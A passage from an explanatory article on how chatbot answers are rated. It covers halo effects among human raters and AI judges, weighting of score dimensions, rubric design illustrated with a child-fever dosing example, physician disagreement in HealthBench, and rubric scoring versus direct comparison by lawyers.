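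Participants declared a tie 65% of the time on trust, ethics and safety, but only 10% of the time on the overall winner. The models may have been about equally trustworthy, or the conversations may have given people no way to tell. Most conversations were requests for information on subjects such as health, sport and cooking. Petrova and colleagues recommend using scenarios designed to test trust. Because of the ties, the trust ranking averages about 600 decisive votes per model, compared with about 1,500 for the overall ranking. Magistral's 12th place on trust is therefore less certain than its other ranks.

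A single vote would also have hidden how often participants picked an overall winner between two models they rated equal on task performance. Participants aged 18 to 34 declared a tie on task performance 32% of the time but on the overall winner only 9.7% of the time, so they did this in at least 22% of comparisons. For people aged 55 and over, the figure was at least 26%. Communication style may have decided many of these cases, since participants declared a tie on it only 17% to 20% of the time.

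Rankings varied more by age than by ethnicity or politics. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political ones. Among Americans, Magistral Medium ranked first with those aged 18 to 34 but fifth with those aged 55 and over; among Britons, it ranked second and tenth with the same age groups. Many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate, so chance must account for some of these differences. But the groups were of similar size, and chance should have affected all three comparisons about equally, so the greater variation by age is probably real.

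### Can raters tell the dimensions apart?

Petrova and colleagues chose their dimensions after a pilot study in which 514 Americans rated chatbots on 30 qualities, from accuracy to cultural awareness. They expected the ratings to form five groups, but when they fitted a statistical model with those groups, the estimated correlation between task effectiveness and reasoning was 1.006. A real correlation can't exceed 1, so the researchers had no grounds in these ratings for treating the two as different, and they settled on four broader dimensions. One of these, "core task performance and reasoning", combined eight of the original ratings. Their Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely a set of ratings moves together, was 0.969, implying an average correlation of about 0.8 between pairs of ratings.

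Scores for different qualities may be correlated because a chatbot that is good at one thing tends to be good at the rest, or because people form one overall impression and score everything to match. Psychologists call this second possibility the halo effect. Edward Thorndike described it in 1920, after noticing that army officers tended to give the same man similar marks for physique, intelligence and character. To separate the two explanations, a researcher has to change one quality and see whether the scores for another also change.

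*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether crowdworkers can judge qualities separately by showing them some answers that belonged to a different prompt. These answers were irrelevant, but no more likely than others to be false or self-contradictory. The crowdworkers still marked more of them as false and as self-contradictory, even though the instructions said that a correct but irrelevant answer should pass on factuality. They did not mark the mismatched answers down for repetition or formatting, so they weren't simply marking every fault.

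In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues told AI models to answer in different tones, then personally checked a sample of the answers. The results below leave out refusals.

| Tone | Answers crowdworkers marked as false | Answers the researchers marked as false |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers' factuality scores ranked the three tones in the opposite order to the researchers' scores. The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each tone, too few to show that assertive answers contained more errors. It is much clearer that the crowdworkers missed errors in assertive answers. They were asked to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but a confident tone seems to have persuaded many of them that an answer was true. A separate factuality score of this kind could do more harm than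 an overall vote, because a developer may mistake it for a fact check.

Asking raters about separate dimensions can also change their overall scores. Some of Hosking and colleagues' raters looked for specific errors before giving an overall score, and others gave only the overall score. Errors lowered the overall scores more consistently among raters who had looked for them first. Checking for errors first may be an improvement if it makes people read more carefully, but the difference means that overall scores from the two procedures aren't comparable.

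### Do AI judges keep dimensions apart?

AI judges mix dimensions up too. When Li and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, had a language model score a summary for relevance, its reasoning included the point that the summary was "somewhat disjointed", which is a matter of coherence. They designed a measure called CorrGap to show how much this affects the scores. For relevance, it works as follows:

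1. People score every text on every dimension. The researchers convert each score to a percentile, because people score some dimensions more generously than others.
2. For each text, they calculate how far its relevance percentile is from the average of its other percentiles.
3. Among texts with the same human score for relevance, they put the half with the largest differences in an "uneven" group and the rest in an "even" group. Both groups then have the same mix of relevance scores.
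4. In each group, they calculate the correlation between the judge's relevance scores and people's.

CorrGap = |correlation in the even group − correlation in the uneven group|

A judge that considers only relevance should do equally well in both groups, but one influenced by fluency will do worse in the uneven group, where fluency is a poor guide to relevance. If the two correlations are 0.50 and 0.30, CorrGap is 20 points.

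Li and Chaturvedi checked CorrGap on FactScore, which splits a summary into small claims and tests each one against the source. Style has little chance to affect FactScore, and its CorrGap for factual consistency was only 5 to 6 points, which was not statistically significant. General-purpose AI judges scoring the same quality had gaps of 12 to 22 points.

Human error could also produce a gap. If a rater mistakenly gives a fluent, coherent text a low relevance score, the text goes into the uneven group, and a judge that scores it correctly appears to be wrong. FactScore's small gap suggests this isn't the main cause, though, and human raters agreed with one another about equally often in both groups. But equal agreement doesn't rule out a halo effect shared by all the raters, and Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers seem to have shared one.

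The researchers then tested ten language models as judges of news summaries, chat replies, stories and summaries of reviews. They used up to three scoring methods per model, for 24 combinations. The gap was significant on some dimensions in every combination, and on all four dimensions for news summaries in 22 of the 24. Average gaps ranged from 12 to 22 points. Larger models usually agreed with people more often, but their gaps were not reliably smaller.

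Telling a judge to ignore the other dimensions made almost no difference. Li and Chaturvedi's DimCheck method worked better. The judge first writes its reasoning, and a language model then deletes any evidence that belongs to another dimension, checking one dimension at a time. The judge then scores again from what is left. This reduced the average gap from 18.3 to 16.4 points for one model, from 16.1 to 14.2 for another and from 16.4 to 13.9 for a third, with little change in how well the scores matched people's. Most of the gap remains, so a developer shouldn't treat an AI judge's five scores as five independent pieces of evidence.

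### When extra scores explain a result without changing it

Scores that overlap heavily can still be useful for diagnosis. In *SpeechCritic*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked native Japanese speakers to compare two Japanese recordings, mostly synthetic, with an English original. Three listeners judged each pair, first choosing an overall winner and then comparing the recordings on the speaker's voice, emotion, timing, pronunciation and audio glitches, with ties allowed.

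To see whether the five dimensions explained the overall choice, Huo and colleagues gave each one a score:

(votes for A − votes for B) / number of raters

If two of three listeners preferred A's emotion and the third heard no difference, emotion scored 0.67. If one preferred B's timing and two heard no difference, timing scored −0.33. The sum of the five scores predicted the overall winner in 93.0% of 302 comparisons. A formula that could weight each dimension differently did no better, at 92.1%. For Spanish recordings, where listeners agreed less, the sum predicted the winner 82.6% of the time.

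The 93% figure overstates how well the dimension votes predict the overall winner, because the same listeners gave both kinds of verdict. They also chose the overall winner first, and may have adjusted their other answers to justify it. All three listeners agreed on the winner in 60% of the 302 comparisons. That rate would result if each listener independently had an 84% chance of choosing the more popular recording, in which case two separate panels would pick the same winner about 87% of the time. The dimension votes matched the panel's choice more closely than a second panel's overall vote probably would have, much as correctness matched helpfulness too closely in HelpSteer2.

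A developer who only wants to know which recording won would gain little from the five extra questions and would do better to pay for another listener. Someone trying to improve a speech system does need them, because fixing an accent takes different work from fixing the timing. The ties also show that emotion was much more likely than audio glitches to separate two recordings. In the test data, most listeners heard no difference in glitches in 88% of pairs, in pronunciation in 70%, and in emotion in only 25%.

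An AI judge that gets better at picking winners doesn't necessarily get better at explaining its choices. Huo and colleagues trained a judge on machine-written verdicts and then rewarded it for correct ones. Its accuracy on the overall winner rose from 69.5% to 71.8%, but its score on the five dimensions fell from 52.4 to 47.6 out of 100. The reward ignored every dimension on which the reference verdict was a tie, so it did nothing to keep the judge accurate on those.

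Extra scores are more likely to change a ranking when they add information that raters can't easily judge. A factuality score from the person who cast the overall vote may mostly repeat that vote, whereas a check against sources could overturn it.

### Weights are value choices

Once the scores exist, someone has to decide whether to combine them. Suppose answers P and Q have these scores from 0 to 1:

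| | Accuracy | Clarity | Tone | Weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | **0.76** | 0.67 |
| Q | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.74 | **0.77** |

P wins if accuracy counts for 60% of the composite score, and Q wins if all three dimensions count equally. If clarity and tone split the remaining weight evenly, P and Q tie when accuracy counts for about 56%. The right weights depend on what the answers are for, not on any measurement of P and Q. The developer of a drug-dosing tool should choose different weights from the developer of a tool for writing condolence letters. Equal weights are also a value choice, even though they look neutral. Arena has to make the same kind of choice when it decides how much factual accuracy should count in a ranking.

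The weight a developer assigns to a quality can also differ from its actual influence on the result. In HelpSteer2, correctness scores varied about twice as much as coherence scores, with standard deviations of 1.27 and 0.65. If a developer averaged the two, correctness would have about twice as much influence on which answer ranked higher. Rescaling both sets of scores to the same spread would fix this, but it would also magnify small differences on a dimension where every answer is good.

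People's stated priorities, an obvious source of weights, are a poor guide to their ratings. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed 1,396 people in the PRISM dataset who had scored the importance of various qualities from 0 to 100 before rating any chatbot. Helpfulness averaged 90, factuality 89 and reflecting the person's own values 54. Adding these priorities to a statistical model did not improve its predictions of which answers each person would prefer.

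People who cared more about a quality gave slightly higher ratings to chatbots that other participants considered strong on it. But length, which the questionnaire never mentioned, had a bigger effect on ratings than any other text feature Chen and colleagues measured. Answers that were one standard deviation longer scored an average of 5.6 points higher on the 100-point scale, and participants also tended to see longer answers as more factual.

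A developer could instead calculate the weights that best reproduce people's overall scores. In PRISM, such weights would favor long answers. Hosking and colleagues did this calculation for different kinds of error and found that refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. These weights describe what raters rewarded, which may include habits that the developer wanted separate scores to correct.

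The choice of weights often makes little difference. Chen and colleagues profiled each of PRISM's 21 models using participants' ratings of seven qualities, and the average correlation between qualities was 0.92. With correlations that high, almost any weights will give a similar ranking. The halo effect may partly explain the correlations, so a ranking that barely changes with the weights doesn't necessarily mean that each model is equally good at everything.

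### Profiles and Pareto comparison

A developer can avoid choosing weights by publishing a profile, which lists the scores side by side and lets readers decide how much each quality matters. A law firm might choose P for its accuracy, while a greeting-card company might choose Q for its tone. Profiles work well for someone choosing between a few models, but training usually needs a single number.

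Pareto comparison then removes answers that no one has a reason to choose. One answer dominates another if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. Suppose a third answer, R, scores 0.6 for accuracy, 0.6 for clarity and 0.5 for tone. P is more accurate and equal on the rest, so it dominates R, and no set of positive weights could rank R above P. Neither P nor Q dominates the other, so both remain as options.

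Petrova and colleagues' chart ranks Gemini 2.5 Pro first of 28 models on all five questions, so a buyer who trusts the scores can pick it without deciding how much weight to give each question. However, their discussion puts a DeepSeek model first on communication style. If that is correct, the choice between those two models does depend on the weights. Choosing between Grok 3 and Magistral Medium is harder because one ranked higher on task performance and the other on fluidity.

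The method becomes less useful with more dimensions. If scores on different dimensions were unrelated, one of two answers would dominate the other 25% of the time with three dimensions, 6% with five and 0.05% with FLASK's full list of 12. Real scores are correlated, so domination is more common, but most options will still remain when the list of dimensions is long. Small errors can also keep options from being eliminated, since an answer that is much worse on four dimensions remains if it scores 0.01 higher on the fifth. Developers can reduce this problem by treating differences within the margin of error as ties.

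## How can a written standard reduce disagreement between raters?

Scoring accuracy and clarity separately does little good if raters disagree about what "accurate" and "clear" mean. A written standard can define these terms and list what a good answer must contain. But its writer must first decide whether raters should give their own opinions or apply a policy that someone else has chosen.

### Recording opinions or applying a policy

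Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish descriptive from prescriptive annotation. In descriptive annotation, raters give their own views, as in a survey, and the developer keeps the differences. In prescriptive annotation, raters apply one stated policy, even if they disagree with it. A researcher studying what people find hateful needs descriptive annotation, while a social media company training a filter to enforce its rules needs prescriptive annotation. If a dataset's creators don't choose between the two, their labels may neither measure the range of opinion nor follow one policy consistently.

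Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20. All three groups labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not, but each group received different instructions.

| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
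| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Agreement of 74% is only slightly better than the 67% or so that chance alone would have produced, based on the kappa. The group with only a short definition did no better, even though its members knew they had criteria to apply, and they tended to disagree about the same posts as the first group. They probably relied on their own views. A rater who has to pick the more "helpful" of two answers, with only a sentence or two explaining the term, is in much the same position.

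Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, also found that definitions and a little practice may not be enough. They explained to 80 people what they meant by subjective and value-based responses, then asked whether questions to a chatbot required such a response. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa, was only 0.21. However, they had chosen 50 questions on which two automatic filters disagreed, so these were probably harder than average.

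Raters can agree on how to apply a detailed policy without agreeing with the policy itself, just as soccer referees can agree that a player was offside while thinking the offside rule is a bad one. Röttger and colleagues assigned people at random, so the group with detailed guidelines probably held views as varied as those of the group without any. Its members agreed more because they were applying the guidelines instead of giving their own opinions. Nobody asked them for those opinions, so there is no way to know how many would have endorsed their own labels.

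Agreement doesn't show that the policy is good either. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of UCLA researchers who classified television shows by how violent they were and worked hard to make their raters agree. They succeeded, but *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Few viewers would have recognized those labels as a measure of violence.

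A written policy has the advantage that outsiders can read it and object to it, which they can't do with the private standards behind a set of votes.

A developer can also choose between the two approaches for each criterion. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) gives the example of clinicians checking medical notes written by AI. Whether a note kept the instruction to seek emergency care is a factual question, so if clinicians disagree, someone has made a mistake. But they can have good reasons to disagree about whether a note is complete enough, and that disagreement is worth keeping.

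### From "helpful" to a checklist

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot, "My daughter has a fever. How much acetaminophen can I give her?" Three raters may disagree about whether the best answer gives a dose, asks how much the girl weighs, or sends the parent to a pharmacist. Even if they agree about the medicine, they may prefer different answers because they are picturing different children.

The developer should therefore start by supplying the missing context. The prompt could add that the girl is two years old, weighs 12 kilograms and has taken no other medicine, and that the parent has a liquid with 160 milligrams per 5 milliliters. If the developer wants to test how the chatbot handles vague questions, the prompt should stay vague, and the criteria should include whether the chatbot asks for the child's weight.

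Next, the developer has to define "helpful". Here it could mean that the parent can give a safe dose and knows when to get help. Shared guidelines may not be enough if raters can interpret an important word differently. In an audit cited by *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, three urologists applied the same guidelines to transcripts of 124 consultations, but reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's warnings were "meaningful".

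The definition then becomes a list of conditions a rater can check. The figures below follow common dosing advice for children, though in a real project a clinician should write or approve them.

| Vague wording | Checkable criterion |
|---|---|
| Gives the right dose | Gives a single dose of 120 to 180 milligrams (10 to 15 per kilogram) |
| Is practical | Gives the dose in milliliters of this liquid |
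| Explains the timing | Tells the parent to wait at least four hours between doses |
| Is cautious | Sets a limit of five doses in 24 hours |
| Covers other risks | Warns that other cold medicines may contain acetaminophen |
| Mentions when to get help | Names at least one symptom that needs urgent care |

Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) set out four rules for rubric criteria in *Rubricon*, a system that writes rubrics automatically. Each criterion should have an explicit condition for passing, test only one requirement, make sense without outside references and not depend on another criterion. "Gives the right dose" breaks the third rule because a rater would have to know or look up the dose. "Gives the dose and the timing" breaks the second because it tests two requirements. Two raters could both notice that the timing is missing and still disagree about whether giving only the dose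 is enough to pass.

Even good criteria leave borderline cases, so the standard should include examples of them. An answer might recommend "about a teaspoon", which is roughly 5 milliliters, and the developer could decide that this fails because kitchen spoons vary in size. An answer that tells the parent to call a doctor "if she gets worse" would also fail, because it names no symptom. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), where two groups of physicians applied the same criteria to the same AI answers, the hard cases often involved plausible answers that only implied an emergency threshold or a limit on medication. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labeled what writers reveal about themselves, one borderline case was the sentence "I was vegetarian 10 years ago", and the team clarified how to treat statements about the past.

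The next step is to test the guidelines in a pilot. In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026), raters tried out the guidelines on about 50 samples and asked about anything unclear. The researchers revised the guidelines before the main study, in which five people labeled each item. Raters need to work independently, because if they confer, their agreement may only show that one of them persuaded the others.

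The researchers argue that unclear guidelines didn't cause the disagreements left after this process, since all five raters gave different labels only about 1% of the time. This is weak evidence, because raters choosing at random among five labels would all differ only 3.8% of the time, and an ambiguous rule with two possible readings would normally split the raters between two labels rather than five.

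A better check is to examine each split. Kraus and Kroll recommend asking whether it came from a badly designed task, an ambiguous instruction or a real difference in judgment. If two raters split over the teaspoon, one more sentence in the standard will settle it. If they split because one thinks a chatbot should never give a dose for a child, rewording won't help, and the developer has to decide the policy. The developer should test the revised standard on new items, since raters who have discussed the old ones will agree on those anyway.

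The list as a whole needs testing too. Tkachenko and colleagues have a language model write bad answers, then look for defects that the rubric misses. An answer could meet all six criteria above and still suggest giving the girl aspirin, which can be dangerous for a child with a fever, so the list needs a seventh criterion.

Some criteria should also be binding, so that an answer that fails one is rejected whatever its total score. This would be safer than relying on weights alone. Tkachenko and colleagues give critical criteria a weight of 5, major ones 3 and minor ones 1. An answer with ten times the correct dose could still pass the other five criteria. If the dose were critical and the others major, that answer would earn 75% of the points.

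However, Kraus and Kroll warn that overly rigid rules can keep raters from using their ordinary understanding of a concept, as probably happened with the violent television shows. A checklist suits the fever question because most of what matters in an answer can be checked, but a condolence letter could meet all seven conditions on a list and still be cold.

### Can a model write the criteria?

Writing criteria for every prompt takes a lot of expert time, so developers often have language models do it. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this choice matters, using 1,147 pairs of answers from existing preference datasets. It favored difficult pairs, such as those where the worse answer was longer or sounded more confident.

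For each prompt, two experts independently wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria, each with one requirement. They worked from the prompt alone, so they couldn't adapt the criteria to an answer they liked. A senior reviewer merged the two lists, keeping only criteria with consensus support. The team then removed contradictions and overlaps, and also tested some of the rubrics on other answers.

Seven language models then judged the pairs, and Zhang, Zhou and colleagues counted how often each picked the answer that people had preferred. The models did so 39% to 57% of the time with no rubric, 47% to 60% with rubrics they wrote themselves, and 73% to 85% with the human-written rubrics. Writing more criteria didn't close the gap. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell slightly, from 48.0% to 46.8%, when it went from 4 sampled rubrics to 32.

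To find out whether the problem was the judges or the criteria, the researchers had two people and Google's Gemini judge 100 of the pairs with both kinds of rubric.

| Judge | Human-written rubric | Gemini-written rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

When the criteria were written by a model instead of experts, people lost about as much accuracy as Gemini did, so the criteria were the main problem. One prompt read, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings". The experts' criteria required an answer to ask the user for the missing interest rate instead of guessing it. The model's criteria covered the arithmetic instead, and favored an answer that assumed a rate of 3% over one that asked for the rate.

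The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs, because these were hard enough that some judges without a rubric did worse than chance. The results also don't show that rubrics help people, because no human rater judged the 100 pairs without one. The raters who scored 61% might have done better by ignoring the criteria. The experts' rubric for the savings question is also a policy choice, even if a sensible one, and some users would prefer a rough estimate with the assumption stated.

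Models can write much better criteria if they learn from people's choices. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, showed a model about 36,600 pairs of answers, with the preferred one known, and had it propose criteria that distinguished the two. Their system then picked six of these criteria for each new prompt. With the same judge, it reached 82.8% on RubricBench, compared with 83.1% for the human rubrics and 59.0% for rubrics the judge wrote itself. It still trailed the human rubrics on safety, at 83.8% against 92.5%. Criteria learned this way also reproduce any bias the raters shared, as do weights fitted to raters' overall scores.

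Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, tested model-written criteria in another way. They used 105 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, for which physicians wrote the criteria. A language model edited its answers until they supposedly met every criterion another model had written. The researchers then counted how many of the physicians' criteria the edited answers met that the originals had not. The net gain was 11% with criteria by Anthropic's Opus 5, but there was no statistically significant gain with criteria by two open-weight models.

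When the model instead edited its answers to fail the model-written criteria, the edited answers failed 55% to 70% of the physicians' criteria they had previously met. A developer can therefore use model-written criteria to detect when answers have become worse, but the criteria are a poor target for improving answers.

Likewise, answers edited to meet all the physicians' criteria scored only slightly higher on the models' lists. Each list may contain criteria that the other lacks. Skalnes and colleagues didn't compare two physicians' lists for the same question, so it is unclear how well one expert's criteria would predict another's.

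### Why physicians disagree about the same criteria

HealthBench also shows how much experts disagree once they have a written standard. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analyzed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether an answer met one of 34 criteria. The judgments covered 29,511 answer-criterion pairs, and physicians disagreed on 22.5% of them. Since 77% of all judgments were that the answer met the criterion, physicians would have disagreed about 35% of the time by chance alone. Kappa was therefore only about 0.36.

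Borgohain and Mariathas calculated how much of the variance came from each source, both in the verdicts and in whether physicians disagreed.

| Source | Share of variance in verdicts | Share of variance in disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | 15.8% | 3.6–6.9% |
| Physician | 2.4% | Not estimated |
| Everything else | 81.8% | 93.1–96.4% |

Knowing which criterion a physician applied helps predict whether an answer will pass, but is much less helpful for predicting whether a second physician will agree. Strict or lenient individuals explain little of the disagreement, since removing the votes of seven unusual physicians lowered it by only 0.06 percentage points. Physicians disagreed somewhat more often on criteria that called for a value judgment, while the medical specialty of the case made little difference.

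Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that much of the disagreement is structural and that better rubrics alone won't remove it. That may be true, but the large amount of disagreement that remains is weak evidence for it.

The 81.8% includes differences between answers as well as disagreement between physicians, because the model had no separate term for the answer under review. If one answer clearly met a criterion and another clearly didn't, that difference counted toward the 81.8% even when the physicians agreed about both. Judging from the overall rates of passing and disagreement, such differences account for about a quarter of it.

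The share of variance in disagreement is misleading for a different reason. In 94.1% of cases, exactly two physicians graded the response, so the data record only whether those two agreed. Suppose physicians disagree 15% of the time on half the criteria and 30% of the time on the other half. The second half causes twice as many disagreements, but knowing which half a criterion belongs to would explain only about 3% of the variance, because chance largely determines whether any given pair disagrees.

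The same arithmetic applies to HealthBench. If criteria explain 3.9% of the variance in disagreement, the figure from one of the models, their disagreement rates have a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. Physicians would disagree about 31% of the time on a criterion one standard deviation above the average, and about 14% of the time on one that far below it. That difference is large enough to matter when choosing between criteria. The study compared existing criteria without rewriting any, so it can't show how much a rewrite would help.

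Some of the remaining disagreement may come from physicians being inconsistent in their own judgments. No physician graded the same case twice, but Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who looked at the same borderline breast biopsies again repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that repeated judgments can separate this inconsistency from lasting differences between raters. The lasting part is the rate at which different raters disagree minus the rate at which one rater contradicts an earlier verdict. If two physicians disagreed on 22% of cases and each contradicted themselves on 15%, only 7 percentage points would reflect lasting differences. More raters per case would average out much of the other 15.

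For 8,526 of the cases, physicians had determined in a separate group process what kind of uncertainty the prompt contained.

| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases | Physicians disagreed | Odds compared with no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | – |
| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

The odds of disagreement were 0.39 (0.28/0.72) for prompts with missing context or ambiguous wording and 0.15 (0.132/0.868) for clear prompts, an odds ratio of 2.55. Genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect on disagreement, which is plausible because physicians can agree that the evidence is unclear and that a good answer should include that caveat.

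Missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variance. But if physicians had disagreed on prompts with these problems no more often than on clear ones, disagreement across the 8,526 cases would have fallen by almost a third, from 19.2% to 13.3%.

That estimate is optimistic because nobody added the missing facts and asked the physicians again. Vague prompts may also come with harder criteria, such as whether the chatbot asked the right questions. Of HealthBench's seven groups of criteria, the one on seeking context had the highest rate of disagreement, at 30%. Still, adding a missing fact such as a child's weight to a prompt takes little effort, and it is the best-supported remedy.

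### Rewriting the rubric for an AI grader

AI judges also work from written criteria, and changing the rubric can bring their scores closer to people's. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* by having two older models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, grade student essays and AI answers to instructions. They measured agreement using Kendall's tau, which compares how two graders order every pair of texts. Tau is 1 if the orders are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated.

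Each model scored all the criteria in one request, then each criterion in a separate request, and then each criterion in a separate request with three graded examples and more context.

| Task and model | All criteria at once | One at a time | One at a time, with examples and context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word choice in one set of essays, GPT-4o | 0.439 | 0.452 | 0.554 |
| Word choice in one set of essays, Llama | 0.527 | 0.547 | 0.507 |
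| Following instructions, GPT-4o | 0.167 | 0.464 | 0.471 |
| Following instructions, Llama | 0.166 | 0.445 | 0.426 |

Scoring criteria one at a time usually helped, and it helped a great deal on the instruction task. Each instruction came with a list of yes-or-no questions, and the models gave far too many yes answers when they answered the whole list at once. Adding examples and context improved GPT-4o's essay grading on nearly every criterion but had mixed effects on Llama's. It had little effect on the instruction task, perhaps because the examples came from different instructions with different questions.

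Examples may need explanations to be useful. When the researchers cut the 10 to 18 examples in the original essay rubrics to three, GPT-4o's agreement with people fell on two assignments whose examples had included reasons for their scores. Agreement rose on a third assignment, whose examples had not included reasons.

Splitting a judgment into criteria didn't reliably help. On the instruction task, both models agreed with people more when they gave a single overall score (tau of 0.536 for GPT-4o and 0.470 for Llama) than when they used any version of the checklist. Huynh and colleagues suggest this is partly because the checklist score is the share of questions answered yes, so a trivial requirement counts as much as a vital one.

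Only the AI graders saw the edited rubrics. The human scores came from existing datasets, so the experiment can't show whether the same edits would make people agree with one another. Agreement between people does seem to matter for AI graders, whose overall scores on the instruction task were significantly closer to the human scores where all three human raters had agreed.

A high rate of agreement with people can also hide dangerous mistakes. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* gives an example in which a judge agrees with clinicians on 90% of notes but misses five unsafe ones. Those five could be a tenth of the unsafe notes or all of them, and the agreement rate would still be 90%. Developers should report how many failures a judge misses on each critical criterion, as well as how often it agrees with people.

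### Removing disagreement and overruling it

A written standard can remove a disagreement, so that raters who have read it no longer want to give their earlier verdicts, or it can overrule the disagreement, so that they would give those verdicts again if they were free to. Agreement rises in both cases, so the agreement rate doesn't show which one happened.

A developer can find out whether a written standard has resolved raters' disagreement by asking them two questions: whether an answer meets the standard, and then which answer they would personally choose. If raters disagreed because a definition was unclear or they lacked a fact, fixing that should raise agreement on both questions. If agreement rises only on the first, the raters are following a policy that some of them reject. Röttger and colleagues put a version of each question to different people, so their experiment measured how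 much agreement detailed guidelines can produce, but not how much personal disagreement the guidelines removed.

In the fever example, stating the girl's weight and the correct dose would remove some of the disagreement, but a rater who thinks chatbots shouldn't give doses for children would still object after marking the answer as a pass. Experts who judged the safety of AI in mental health also disagreed, which *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) attributes to different clinical philosophies that averaging their scores can't reconcile. A rubric based on one of those philosophies would probably make their scores agree, but they would still disagree about how to treat patients.

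Overruling raters is sometimes right. A hospital is responsible for what its chatbot tells parents, so it can't let each rater decide whether the dose matters. But the resulting labels show only whether answers follow the hospital's policy. To learn whether parents or clinicians support that policy, the hospital has to ask them separately.

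## Do detailed rubrics identify quality better than direct comparison?

A hospital that wants its chatbot to follow a policy has to write the policy down, but a developer who only wants to know which of two answers is better can ask an expert to compare them without a rubric. Researchers have tried both rubrics and direct comparison with lawyers, specialists in Chinese painting and professional translators.

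The argument for rubrics is that they make reasons explicit and reusable. A lawyer whose memo lost points for leaving out a filing deadline knows what to fix, and another rater or an AI judge can apply the same criterion to the next memo. Direct comparison lacks both advantages but is easier. Raters don't have to decide what deserves a 7, and they can respond to qualities that nobody listed in advance, such as how persuasive an argument is.

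### Thurstone and essay marking

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone set out the theory of comparative judgment in 1927. He assumed that an item makes a slightly different impression each time someone considers it, and that people choose whichever of two items makes the stronger impression at that moment. If the impressions vary independently and with the same standard deviation σ for every item, then:

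P(A beats B) = Φ((average impression of A − average impression of B) / (σ√2))

Φ is again the standard normal distribution. If the averages are one σ apart, A wins 76% of the time. People's inconsistency is useful because the more often they reverse their choice between two items, the closer the items must be. The Bradley-Terry model works the same way with a slightly different curve.

Researchers often use comparative judgment for qualities that are hard to define. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, give the example of 142 Brazilian legislators who compared pairs of government ministries to show which ones their parties would rather run. They reanalyzed 101 datasets, using a common measure of reliability:

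reliability = (variance of the scores − average squared standard error) / variance of the scores

They conclude that about ten comparisons per item are generally enough. They also cite evidence that this measure comes out too high when software chooses each new pair based on earlier results.

Much of the research concerns student essays. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which direct comparison was more reliable than rubric-based marking and took less mental effort. It also cites studies that found a halo effect in rubric scores for essays.

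### A test on legal work

Yang and colleagues used 30 tasks from BigLaw Bench, a private collection owned by the legal AI company Harvey. One task is to revise an indemnification clause to favor the client, and another is to draft questions for prospective jurors. Legal experts had written a rubric for each task, with 2 to 26 criteria and deductions for faults such as invented or irrelevant material.

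The researchers needed a correct ranking to test both methods against, so they had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers at three levels of quality. They asked for "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" work on six qualities at once, including analytical depth, precision and nuance. The model wrote 50 answers to each task at each level, so the results don't depend on a few unusual answers.

Fifty-one lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, judged the answers. For each task, a lawyer received one answer from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared all three pairs. Lawyers alternated between the methods from task to task and never used both on the same task. They produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

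| | Comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Win rate of the higher-level answer | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Tasks where "excellent" ranked above "intermediate" | 29 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

### Why the gap looks so different under the two measures

The win rate is the share of pairs in which the higher-level answer won the comparison or got the higher rubric score, with tied scores counting as half. Random guessing would give 50%, so 66.9% is modest and 54.2% is close to chance.

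To calculate the rank correlation, Yang and colleagues first combined all the judgments on a task. They averaged the rubric scores for each level, and they fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the comparisons. They then measured how well each resulting order matched the intended one, using Spearman's correlation, which for three levels without ties is:

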